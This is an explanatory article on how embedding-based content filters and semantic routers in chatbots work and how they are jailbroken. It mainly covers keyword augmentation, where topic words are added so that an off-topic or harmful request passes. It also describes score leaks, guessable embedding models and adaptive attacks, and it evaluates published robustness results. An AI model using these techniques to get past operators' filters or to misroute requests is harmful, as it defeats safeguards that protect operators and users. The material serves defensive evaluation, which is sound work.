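# Jailbreak attacks on embedding-based content filters and semantic routers

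## How embedding filters and semantic routers decide

In a chatbot on a company's website, filters and routers usually sit between the user and the language model. Filters refuse some messages, and routers pick the model, tool or fixed reply to handle the rest. Many of these filters and routers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter or router compares the embedding of an incoming message with those of a few stored example messages and decides what to do based on how close they are.

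A jailbreak is an input that makes a product do something its operator meant to prevent. The best-known jailbreaks target the language model itself, using wording that gets around its safety training. Others target the components around the model. Components that rely on embeddings have their own weakness, because closeness between embeddings reflects a text's topic much better than the request it contains.

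### Four requests to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for customer questions and pays for every answer the language model behind it produces. Four messages come in.

1. A customer asks how to dispute a card payment. The system should answer.
2. Someone asks for a Python script that renames a folder of photographs. The task is harmless, but the bank would pay for work that has nothing to do with banking. The system should decline, ideally before the expensive model runs.
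3. The same person sends the same task with some banking terms added. The task has not changed, so the system should decline again. This is keyword augmentation, and it can be very easy: a streaming-software chatbot that Needham, in *Semantic Router*, built as a demonstration answered an off-topic question once a remark about the permitted topic came first.
4. Someone asks for a way into another customer's account. Every word of the message is about banking. The system should refuse.

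Some legitimate requests resemble the fourth one. A woman with power of attorney for her father also wants access to an account that isn't hers, and an ideal system would explain the paperwork to her. So the bank can't refuse every message about other people's accounts.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and thresholds

Real embeddings are long lists of numbers. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* documents a filter for companies that route their language model traffic through WSO2's software, and its sample configuration sets 1,536 numbers per text. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but the whole list can be treated as an arrow in a space with 1,536 dimensions, and the arrow's direction is what matters.

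Cosine similarity measures how far two such arrows agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where the length $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the list. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle (unrelated texts, in principle), and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

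In this simplified example, each embedding has only three numbers. The bank's one stored example question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the card dispute has (2, 2, 1). The top line of the cosine formula is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both arrows have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. The table repeats this calculation for all four requests, using invented embeddings and assuming a filter that lets a message through at 0.65 or above.

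| Request | Invented embedding | Cosine with the stored example | Filter at 0.65 | Ideal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card dispute | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | passes | answers |
| Python script | (−2, 1, 2) | 0.11 | refuses | refuses |
| Python script with banking terms | (0, 1, 2) | 0.75 | passes | refuses |
| Way into another customer's account | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | passes | refuses |

The toy example assumes that the third embedding points midway between the stored example and the plain script request. How closely real embedding models match this assumption varies widely. The fourth row shows a different problem. The account request and the card dispute have the same score, so any threshold that admits one also admits the other.

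The threshold is the score at which the filter switches from one decision to the other. The 0.65 in the table is WSO2's default, while Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* filter defaults to 0.8. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, part of its AISIX gateway, have no default because scores vary between embedding models. API7's worked examples use 0.47 for blocking and 0.3 for admitting, but API7 warns against copying either number. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine working similarity checks in software for AI agents and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

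API7 advises scoring a sample of real traffic first, then setting the threshold between the scores of messages the operator wants to allow and those it wants to block. The sample should include short conversational messages. For example, a strict topic filter for a bank will refuse "ok, thanks" because it doesn't resemble a banking question.

Operators can also adjust the threshold in the wrong direction. A jailbreak detector fires when its score reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold lets more attacks through and a lower one causes more false alarms. *Jailbreak Protection*, an older documentation page for the open-source vLLM Semantic Router, reverses this when it recommends 0.9 as the stricter setting for customer support and 0.5 to reduce false alarms in code generation, though another passage on the same page describes the effect correctly. The developers' later paper, *vLLM Semantic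 Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gets the direction right, suggesting 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool where false alarms are the bigger nuisance.

### The decision rules

The simplest rule scores a message by its nearest stored example. Write $\mathbf{q}$ for the embedding of the message, $\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n$ for the embeddings of the examples and $\theta$ for the threshold. The rule matches when

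$$\max_i \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i)\ge\theta.$$

The effect of a match depends on what the stored examples represent. A topic filter stores examples of the permitted topic and refuses inputs that don't match them. A deny-list filter stores forbidden requests or known attacks and refuses inputs that match. A semantic router stores a set of examples for each destination. *Semantic Router* documents Aurelio's open-source library, in which an operator defines each route with a few example inputs and the software picks the route with the highest score above the threshold. The operator can use the same threshold for all routes or set one per route.

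Nearest-example rules need very little data and no training. API7's sample topic filter for a shop has three example questions, and WSO2's sample filter for a coding assistant has four phrases. A prompt matches if it is close to any one example. That suits a bank whose permitted topics have little in common (mortgages, lost cards, opening hours), but one badly chosen example lets through unwanted prompts that are close to it.

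A variant keeps two lists and compares them. The vLLM router can score a message for jailbreaks by taking its similarity to the nearest stored jailbreak and subtracting its similarity to the nearest harmless message:

$$\delta(\mathbf{q})=\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{j})-\max_{b}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{j}$ runs over the stored jailbreaks and $\mathbf{b}$ over the harmless messages. The default threshold for this difference is 0.10. A message equally close to both lists scores 0, however high the two similarities are. *K* nearest neighbours is a related rule that classifies a message by the labels of the few closest examples. The baselines for detecting off-topic prompts in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) include a version of this rule with only three on-topic and three off-topic examples, and the cosine similarity between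 the user's message and the operator's instructions to the chatbot.

A centroid filter replaces the list of examples with their average. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built one for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control. The centroid is

$$\mathbf{C}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{e}_i,$$

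and the filter refuses a message when $\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{C})<T$. The average itself needs only permitted examples, and the team had 86 of them, all written by an expert who handles such enquiries from academics. To choose the threshold $T$ they also needed messages to refuse. They took 86 of those from a Japanese safety test set and picked the value that sorted the 172 messages most accurately.

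Averaging works well for a narrow subject but badly for a scattered one. Suppose the bank stores one question about mortgages and one about lost cards, with equally long embeddings at right angles to each other. Their average, the centroid, points halfway between them. A message identical to the mortgage question has a cosine of 0.71 with the centroid, but scores 1 under the nearest-example rule.

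Some products average the similarities instead of the embeddings, an option in vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025). If all embeddings have length 1, the average of the cosines equals $\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{C})$, so this method is equivalent to a centroid filter with a rescaled threshold.

An embedding classifier learns the boundary from labelled examples of both kinds. The linear support vector machine (SVM) that Rzepka and colleagues compared with their centroid computes

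$$f(\mathbf{q})=w_1q_1+w_2q_2+\dots+w_nq_n+b$$

and admits the message when the result is positive, if positive stands for the permitted topic. Training finds the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ that separate the two groups of examples by the widest margin. Logistic regression uses the same sum and converts it into a probability. The classifier can give weight to whichever directions in the embedding space distinguish the groups, even where these have little to do with overall similarity. But it needs examples of what it should refuse, and an operator can never collect examples of everything that is not banking. The Japanese team used the same 86 permitted and 86 forbidden messages here as for the centroid's threshold. A classifier need not be linear: NVIDIA's *nemoguard jailbreak detect*, a ready-made detector, is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and takes an embedding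 of 768 numbers as its input.

All of these rules embed the message on its own before comparing it with anything. A cross-encoder instead reads two texts together, such as the message and a description of the chatbot's purpose, and outputs a score for how they relate. Every word of one text can then affect how the model processes every word of the other, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible when a model encodes each text separately. A cross-encoder is slower because it has to run again for every pair of texts, whereas an operator can embed stored examples once and reuse the embeddings. It also needs labelled pairs for training, although an operator can use a ready-made model that someone else trained on a general task. Filters that compare a request with the product's purpose often use cross-encoders.

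### Where the components sit in a product

Companies that use language models from several suppliers often put a gateway in front of them. All requests pass through this software, which makes it a natural place for an embedding filter. In Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the operator writes one list of allowed prompts and one of denied prompts. The gateway blocks any message that matches the deny list, even if it also matches the allow list. If the operator has set an allow list, the gateway also blocks any message that matches nothing on it. API7's gateway also checks the deny list before the allow list.

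Which text the gateway embeds matters as much as the rule. By default, Kong's filter checks only the user's latest message. API7's filter scores up to eight messages, newest first. API7 says it scores them separately because unrelated history could dilute the score of a short violation. Liu and colleagues' router has an option that scores every user message and keeps the highest result, to defend against attackers who escalate a little with each turn. This works only if at least one message looks bad on its own.

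The same check can run on the model's answer. API7 recommends a separate policy with its own examples and threshold for this, since answers can score differently from questions. The filter can't score an answer until it is complete, so users of a chatbot that normally shows its reply word by word have to wait. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that filters both questions and answers. The assistant looks up passages in railway documents that are relevant to the user's question, and it rejects the question if its average cosine similarity with those passages is below 0.3. It then compares the model's answer with the same passages and rejects the answer if it scores below 0.5. The second check is partly meant to catch answers that the documents do not support.

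A semantic router uses embeddings to choose a model for each message. According to Kong's *Embedding-based similarity matching in AI Gateway*, the operator writes a short description of each model's purpose, and the gateway embeds these descriptions in advance. The gateway then sends each incoming message to the model with the most similar description. In the example in Kong's *Load balancing* documentation, requests about code go to one OpenAI model and requests about IT support go to another.

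The vLLM Semantic Router uses a more elaborate method, computing up to thirteen kinds of signal for a request, from keyword matches to the language of the text, which the operator combines into rules with AND, OR and NOT. In the deployment that AIBrix's *vLLM Semantic Router* page describes, the gateway sends the request to the router, which extracts the user's message, runs an embedding-based classifier on it, finds the highest-priority rule that matches, and writes the chosen model's name into the request before passing it on. Each rule can have its own instructions for the model and its own safety checks, so the routing decision also determines which protections apply. In vLLM's example of a company IT desk, an urgent security question goes to a specialist model with jailbreak detection switched on, while a general support question goes to the base model with aggressive reuse of stored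 answers. According to the newer documentation, vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak Signal*, the router can check for jailbreaks before it chooses a route.

### Why operators choose embeddings

Embedding filters fall between keyword lists and language models. A list of forbidden words is cheap but fails as soon as someone rephrases. Asking a language model whether a message is acceptable takes time and money for every message, including those the product will refuse anyway. In a demonstration by API7, an embedding filter blocks a message that asks the model to disregard its instructions, though the message's wording appears in none of the stored examples. The vendor chose a threshold that made the demonstration work, but embeddings do have an ability to recognize paraphrases that keyword lists lack.

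Speed depends almost entirely on the embedding model. Rzepka and colleagues note that search libraries can compare a message's embedding with thousands of stored ones in under a millisecond. According to Liu and colleagues, each signal that needs a neural network takes 10 to 120 milliseconds, and their router runs these signals in parallel. Cloud APIM's filter uses a small model on the gateway's own processor, with no outside call and no fee. Larger models take longer. Rzepka and colleagues' best-performing embedding model took about ten times as long as a small one on the laptop they used.

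A nearest-example filter is also easy to maintain, because the operator can cover a new topic by adding a few phrases, without retraining a model. The vLLM project gives this as a main reason for offering embedding rules alongside its trained classifiers.

A filter that recognizes paraphrases of a request does not reliably recognize the request in other languages. Kong warns that the same prompt can score differently in different languages, so a translated request may fall below a deny list's threshold.

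### Topic, intent and difficulty

Filters and routers estimate a request's topic, its intent (what the sender wants to happen), and its difficulty (how capable a model has to be to answer it well). The card dispute and the account break-in share a topic but differ in intent. The Python script has another topic and an innocent intent, and it probably needs a more capable model than the card dispute does.

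Early versions of the vLLM router sorted every request into one of 14 subject categories and chose the model by category alone. vLLM illustrates the problem with a user who asks for urgent help with a security flaw in login code. The router classified the request as computer science and sent it to a general coding model, regardless of its urgency or security risk. The current version has separate signals for subject, complexity and jailbreaks.

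Separate signals do not necessarily rest on separate evidence. The router's complexity score has the same form as its two-list jailbreak score. The operator stores examples of hard and easy requests, and the score is

$$\delta=\max_{h}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{h})-\max_{e}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}),$$

with $\mathbf{h}$ for the hard examples and $\mathbf{e}$ for the easy ones. Above $\theta$ the request counts as hard, below $-\theta$ as easy, and in between as medium. A request is "hard", in other words, if it resembles requests that someone has labelled hard. Not all model routers work this way. RouteLLM, for instance, trains classifiers to predict which of two models a question needs.

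Of the three properties, cosine similarity captures topic best and intent worst. Frias tested a filter meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. It flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The filter flagged none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.832. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a drug from patients with chest pain into an instruction to administer it, and the pair scored 0.96.

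Frias attributes this to how people write. They can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it faithfully in fresh words means replacing nearly all of them. In the test texts, the words a reversal shared with the original made up about 72% of the distinct words in the two texts combined, compared with about 6% for a full restatement. A score that tracks wording will therefore rank the reversal as the closer match.

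This filter was for rewrites. Filtering by topic is easier, because banking questions and requests for Python scripts use different words. But the finding applies to the fourth request to the bank, because "my account" and "her account" differ by only one word. To tell them apart, the filter would have to give that word more weight than all the others.

### What attackers want and what they know

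An attacker may only want free use of the model. Rzepka and colleagues name this as the threat to their export control chatbot, where outsiders send it unrelated work and the host pays. The output can be harmless, as with the Python script.

Other attackers want harmful output, such as instructions for breaking into someone's account. Even if their message passes the filter, the language model behind it may still refuse. A study that counts messages that pass the filter will therefore normally report a higher number than one that counts harmful answers.

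The third aim is to influence which model handles a request. An attacker can add text to the request to try to make a router send it to a model the operator did not intend, perhaps one that is more expensive or has weaker safeguards. Liu and colleagues describe a healthcare configuration in which routing rules keep sensitive queries on the operator's own machines, so misrouting a query could send patient data to an outside company.

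How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can find out. At the least, an attacker sees whether the product answers or refuses, and can try again. Kong's filter also has a verbose mode that shows a blocked user the stored prompt that matched and its distance from the message. Kong advises operators to keep that mode for development and for trusted clients inside the company, and by default the reply leaves out the filter's name. WSO2 has a similar option, off by default, that returns the matched phrase and the score. Such scores help operators adjust their thresholds, but an attacker could also use them to see whether a change of wording brought them closer to getting past the filter, which a refusal alone would not show.

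The embedding model is often easy to guess. API7's and WSO2's documentation both use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small in their examples, and Cloud APIM names the small public model its filter uses. An attacker with the same model can measure the similarity between any two texts without sending the filter any messages. If the attacker also knows the stored examples and the threshold, they can work out in advance which messages will pass.

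An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. A filter that stops other attacks may still fail against an adaptive one, so a test result means little unless we know what the attacker knew.

### Counting the errors

The refusal rate is the share of disallowed requests that the filter refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Neither rate is informative alone. For example, a filter that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. Moving the threshold to improve one rate worsens the other. If the bank in the toy example raised its threshold from 0.65 to 0.8, it would catch the Python script with banking terms, but it would also refuse every genuine customer question that scores between the two values.

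A filter with a low false refusal rate can still annoy many customers, because most traffic is legitimate. If 100 of 10,000 messages deserve refusal, a filter that refuses 95% of bad messages and has a false refusal rate of 2% will refuse 95 bad messages and 198 good ones. Its precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is 32%.

AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a score separates good texts from bad ones before anyone has chosen a threshold. (Some authors write AUROC.) It is the chance that a detector gives a random bad text a higher score than a random good one:

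$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{bad}}>s_{\text{good}}),$$

with ties counted as half. For a topic filter, where a high cosine is a good sign, one turns the score around first. Say three bad texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2. That makes six pairs. The bad text has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the score ranks the texts the wrong way round.

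A good AUC does not guarantee a good filter, because a filter in use has only one threshold. In Frias's tests, the two best of nine embedding set-ups reached an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original, so the embeddings did contain information about meaning. Frias then applied five fixed thresholds taken from real software and vendors' advice, and computed the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad texts caught and the share of good texts let through. No combination of set-up, threshold and task scored above 0.70, and the median was 0.525, close to guessing. One reason is that the best threshold typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs with much shared wording and pairs with little, and the filter cannot detect which kind of pair it is scoring. The test sets were small, with ten pairs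 for each condition and a single annotator, so the exact figures could shift in a larger study.

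## Adding topic words to a request that should be refused

A topic filter gives the whole message a single score. Someone who wants a free Python script from the bank's chatbot can therefore leave the request unchanged and add banking terms to change the score. This technique, called keyword augmentation or keyword stuffing, requires no technical skill or access to the filter. The attacker only needs to know what the product is for, which is usually obvious from the page it appears on.

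### Earlier versions of the attack

Spammers used the same method against email filters, adding words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined two common types of filter that added up a weight for each word, positive if the word pointed to spam and negative if it pointed to legitimate mail. Enough of these "good words" would get a message through whatever else it contained. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no access to the filter, choosing words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, needed 112 words against one filter and 149 against the other. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but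 finding them took over 60,000 test messages.

Thirteen years later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the attack on seven hate speech detectors, several of them neural networks. They appended 10 to 50 random harmless words to each hateful text. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were hateful. One neural network's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27 when the added words were common English ones, and to 0.15 when they were frequent in the harmless part of its training data. Only one detector's score stayed nearly the same. That detector had a separate category for texts that are offensive but not hateful, and most of its training data belonged to that category. Gröndahl and colleagues think the added words had little effect on this detector because harmless words don't make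 a hateful text look like an offensive one.

They also explain why the attack works in only one direction. Adding hateful words to a harmless text makes it hateful, but adding harmless words to a hateful text may not make it any less hateful. A detector that weighs the two kinds of evidence against each other will get this wrong. Similarly, putting mortgage vocabulary in front of a request for a Python script doesn't change what is being requested. An ideal filter would check for an off-topic request anywhere in the message, but an embedding represents the message as a whole.

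### What averaging does to the score

Embeddings don't have a weight for each word, but adding words has a similar effect if the embedding of a combined text lies between the embeddings of its parts. The simplest assumption is that the combined embedding is their average.

In a two-dimensional example where all embeddings have length 1, the permitted topic points along the first axis, so $\mathbf{c}=(1,0)$. The request has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the topic, so its embedding is $\mathbf{q}=(0.20,\,0.98)$. The added words have a similarity of 0.9 to the topic, so their embedding is $\mathbf{w}=(0.90,\,0.44)$. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 refuses the request when it is sent without the added words, because 0.2 is below the threshold.

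The equal-weight average of $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is (0.55, 0.71), an arrow of length 0.90. Its similarity to the topic is

$$\frac{0.55}{0.90}\approx 0.61,$$

and the message passes. The result is higher than 0.55, the plain average of 0.2 and 0.9, because two arrows that point in different directions have an average shorter than either of them, and the cosine formula divides by that length.

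The weights need not be equal. The table shows how the score climbs as the added words take a larger share.

| Weight on the added words | Similarity to the topic | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | refuses |
| 25% | 0.41 | refuses |
| 50% | 0.61 | passes |
| 75% | 0.79 | passes |
| 100% | 0.90 | passes |

The score reaches 0.5 when the added words have about 36% of the weight. If every word counted equally, a 20-word request would need about a dozen added words.

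More generally, write $s_q$ and $s_w$ for the similarities of the request and the added words to the topic, both positive, and $\lambda$ for the weight on the added words. The combined text has the similarity

$$s(\lambda)=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,s_q+\lambda\,s_w}{\lVert(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{q}+\lambda\,\mathbf{w}\rVert}\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,s_q+\lambda\,s_w.$$

The inequality holds because an average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1. So if an encoder averages such vectors, adding words that score higher than the request always raises the overall score.

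The two-dimensional example is the worst case for the attacker because the request and the added words differ from the topic in the same direction. With hundreds of dimensions, they are more likely to differ from it in unrelated directions, so the differences add up to less. The same similarities of 0.2 and 0.9 then combine to about 0.72.

A strict threshold can still stop the attack, but it also causes more false refusals. At a threshold of 0.95, no mixture in the two-dimensional example would pass, since the added words score only 0.9 by themselves.

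The arithmetic is the same for a nearest-example filter, but the attack is probably easier because the added words only have to resemble one stored example. A centroid filter requires them to resemble the average of all the examples.

### How far real encoders average

An embedding model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, letting the tokens influence each other over many layers. It then combines these vectors into one embedding, a step called pooling. Many models pool by taking a plain average. But each vector in that average already reflects the words around it, so averaging the embeddings of separate texts only approximates the embedding of the combined text.

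Adding the embeddings of individual words approximates the embedding of a short phrase quite well. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) added the embeddings of the two words in each of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", and compared the sum with the embedding of the compound. (A sum points in the same direction as an average, so the cosine is the same.) The cosine was about 0.85 for models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for a large OpenAI model. A regression fitted to the data improved this only to between 0.77 and 0.92. Invented compounds such as "zoodough" gave similar results, so the models can't simply have memorized the compounds. For BERT, an older language model, the sums reached 0.89, but random pairs of compounds had cosines in much the same range, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

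For longer texts, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tried to reconstruct each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentence embeddings. The best weighted sum accounted for 88% of the variance on average. They fitted the weights separately to each document, so this is evidence that a document's embedding lies close to some mixture of its sentence embeddings, but not necessarily an equal one.

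Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, calculated how far an average lies from the texts that go into it. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the mean of one minus the cosine over all pairs of $k$ sentences, a measure of how varied they are. Let $C_{\text{mean}}$ be the mean of one minus the cosine between each sentence and the average. Then

$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

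The more varied a group of sentences is, the worse the average of their embeddings represents any one of them. Real encoders follow the same pattern. Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers into single texts and used the model bge-large to embed each text as a whole, rather than averaging sentence embeddings. The more varied the group, the further the text's embedding lay from those of its sentences (rank correlation 0.88).

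Encoders depart from averaging in at least three ways that affect keyword augmentation.

Averaging fixed word vectors gives the same result regardless of word order, but many encoders are sensitive to it. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that after all the words of a text were shuffled, its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.73 with T5 and 0.72 with BERT. Shuffling blocks of eight words gave about 0.9. GPT-2 and RoBERTa were less sensitive. None of these four language models is specialized for sentence similarity, so the figures may not carry over to the embedding models in filters. If they do, a list of terms will score differently from the same terms in a sentence.

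Text at the beginning of an input affects its embedding more than text at the end. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless filler into documents and measured the cosine similarity between the altered and original versions. When the filler amounted to a fifth of the text, the similarity fell to 0.885 if the filler came first and 0.963 if it came last. These figures are averages for one group of models, including bge-m3, which Rzepka and colleagues also used. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that full-text embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the opening segment and 0.73 with the final one. Writers often put the main point first, which might explain some of that difference, but Lee and colleagues still found extra weight on the first sentence after shuffling the sentences. The effect may be weaker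 for most chatbot questions, which are much shorter than the documents in these tests.

**Length.** In some models, longer texts are more similar to each other whatever they are about. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. Under a BGE model, the mean cosine between comments was 0.452 at ten words and 0.612 at 150. Under another sentence encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. So if added topic words raise a score, part of the rise may come from the extra length. An experimenter can check by adding the same number of unrelated words. (Some words also shift the embedding of almost any text, regardless of topic.)

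### The export-control experiment

Rzepka and colleagues measured how keyword augmentation affects the centroid filter and the linear SVM for their Japanese chatbot about export control, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country. They built each filter from the 86 permitted and 86 refused questions, once with each of five embedding models.

For the attack, Rzepka and colleagues used 34 more questions from the safety test set that had supplied the refused training questions, and 336 from a second Japanese collection, AnswerCarefully. The sources mix dangerous requests with questions about other sensitive subjects and harmless questions, such as what kind of disorder ADHD is. The researchers expected such questions to lie closer to trade security than ordinary off-topic messages do, making them a harder test. They didn't build the test around the coding or translation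 jobs that someone looking for free use of a model would probably send.

The team extracted 6,582 export-control terms from a 360-page booklet of the Japan Machinery Center for Trade and Investment. They put one to five random terms before each question and counted the refusals. The table gives the refusal rates at one and five terms.

| Test set | Embedding model | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
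|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 questions | Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |
| | Japanese BERT | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| | bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| 34 questions | Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 88% | 35% | 79% | 12% |
| | Japanese BERT | 91% | 50% | 76% | 71% |
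| | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 97% | 76% | 74% | 18% |
| | bge-m3 | 94% | 71% | 79% | 35% |
| | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 97% | 59% | 100% | 100% |

Adding five random terms sharply reduced refusals for nearly every combination of filter and embedding model. The centroid filter with multilingual-e5 did worst, refusing only 30 of the 336 questions.

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is more robust than the SVM. With bge-multilingual-gemma2 embeddings and five added terms, the centroid filter refused all 336 questions, while the SVM let 163 through.

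With each of the other four models, the SVM refused more of the larger set at five terms than the centroid filter did, by margins from 6 percentage points (Japanese BERT) to 60 (multilingual-e5). Averaged over all five models, the SVM refused 62% and the centroid filter 43%. On the smaller set, the centroid filter was also ahead with Japanese BERT, 24 refusals to 17, but well behind with the remaining three. The data support only the narrower conclusion that one combination of filter and embedding model did far better than the others. An operator who relied on the general conclusion could end up with the weakest combination in the study, a centroid filter on multilingual-e5.

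Rzepka and colleagues report no refusal rates for the questions without added terms, so some of the numbers are hard to interpret. For example, the centroid filter with multilingual-e5 refused 55% of the larger set when one term was added, but it might already have been letting many of the plain questions through. The decline in refusals from one term to five is easier to attribute to the attack, but it could be partly due to length, since they did not test unrelated words.

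### Purity or a strict threshold

The team argues that the gemma2 result occurs because the centroid works as a "purity filter". They say the permitted questions form a tight cluster, so any added text, even export-control terms, dilutes the message's focus and moves it away from the centre. The SVM instead has a learned boundary, and added terms can pull a question across it.

The contrast between the two filters is not as deep as that makes it sound. For a question of length 1, the centroid rule

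$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{C})\ge T \quad\text{is the same as}\quad \frac{\mathbf{C}}{\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert}\cdot\mathbf{q}-T\ge 0,$$

which is the linear SVM's formula with $\mathbf{C}/\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert$ as the weights and $-T$ as the offset. Both filters cut the space with a flat boundary, and an attacker can cross either one. They differ in which way the boundary faces and how far it is from the permitted questions.

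If the encoder averages the parts of a request, adding export-control terms to an unrelated question moves it closer to the permitted topic, provided the terms score higher than the question. The question dilutes the terms, since by Gao and colleagues' formula the mixture can't match either part perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, the added words scored 0.9 on their own and the mixture scored 0.61, which was still far above the question's 0.2. Added terms can push a question away from the centroid only if they score lower than the question or the encoder departs substantially from averaging.

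An alternative explanation is that the added terms moved the questions towards the centroid, but not close enough to meet a strict threshold. The SVM's results with gemma2 fit this explanation. With five added terms, 163 of the 336 questions crossed the SVM's boundary, so the terms must have shifted their embeddings considerably. None crossed the centroid filter's threshold, which may have been further away.

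There is also some evidence for purity. With gemma2 on the larger set, the centroid filter missed five questions at one term, three at two terms and none after that. If more terms always meant a higher score, the misses should have increased. With Japanese BERT, the centroid filter's refusal rate stopped falling after about three terms and stayed near 57%. Both patterns could arise if a list of loose terms looks less like a question as it grows. But five misses are few, and even a paired test of the same questions at one and five terms gives a p-value of about 0.06. Averaging also predicts the levelling off, because as an attacker adds random terms, the message approaches the average of the booklet's vocabulary, after which extra terms hardly change the score.

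The two explanations predict different results for legitimate users. If the threshold was merely strict, the filter should refuse a fair number of genuine export-control questions that were not used to build it. Rzepka and colleagues can't check this, because they used all 86 permitted questions to compute the centroid and set the threshold, and they report no false refusal rate.

The false refusal rate was not necessarily high. They chose the threshold for its accuracy on the training questions, so it can't have been strict enough to refuse most of the permitted ones. If it lay just below the lowest-scoring of the 86, a new question of the same kind would have about a 1 in 87 chance of scoring lower, and a false refusal rate near 1% would be excellent. But an expert wrote all 86 questions. Real users make typing errors, send follow-up questions that don't mention the topic, and describe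 their equipment in everyday words. The filter's false refusal rate on such questions is unknown.

A few measurements would settle most of these questions. The booklet terms could be scored on their own. If they fall below the gemma2 threshold, adding more of them was unlikely to work, and the perfect refusal rate is little evidence of how the filter would handle an attacker with better words. The terms could also be added to genuine questions. If purity is the right explanation, the filter should also refuse some of these, which would be a problem for customers who write long, detailed enquiries. A fair comparison of the centroid filter with the SVM would set both to the same false refusal rate on new permitted questions before attacking them.

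### Small samples and random terms

Refusing all 34 questions is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 8%, because a filter with that rate would still refuse all 34 about one time in 17. The 336 refusals out of 336 are much stronger evidence and put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.9%. Both limits hold only for questions like those in the test sets and for terms drawn in the same way.

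Adding random terms is a weak attack. Five random entries from a list of 6,582 will often have little to do with one another, or with anything in the 86 permitted questions. Lowd and Meek found that word choice made a large difference in attacks on spam filters. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had used this tactic for so long that the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Adding common English words helped, but it took 845 to 2,110 of them to get half the blocked spam through. Choosing common words that were also rare in spam cut this to 112 in the best case, and testing words against the filter cut it to 9.

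The numbers for spam filters that add up word weights don't transfer to embedding filters, but the ranking of the attackers probably does. Someone who knows the embedding model can compare candidate words on their own computer and keep those that score best. A fluent sentence about the topic may score higher than a list of terms. Rzepka and colleagues didn't test either kind of attacker, let alone an adaptive attack designed around the centroid and its threshold.

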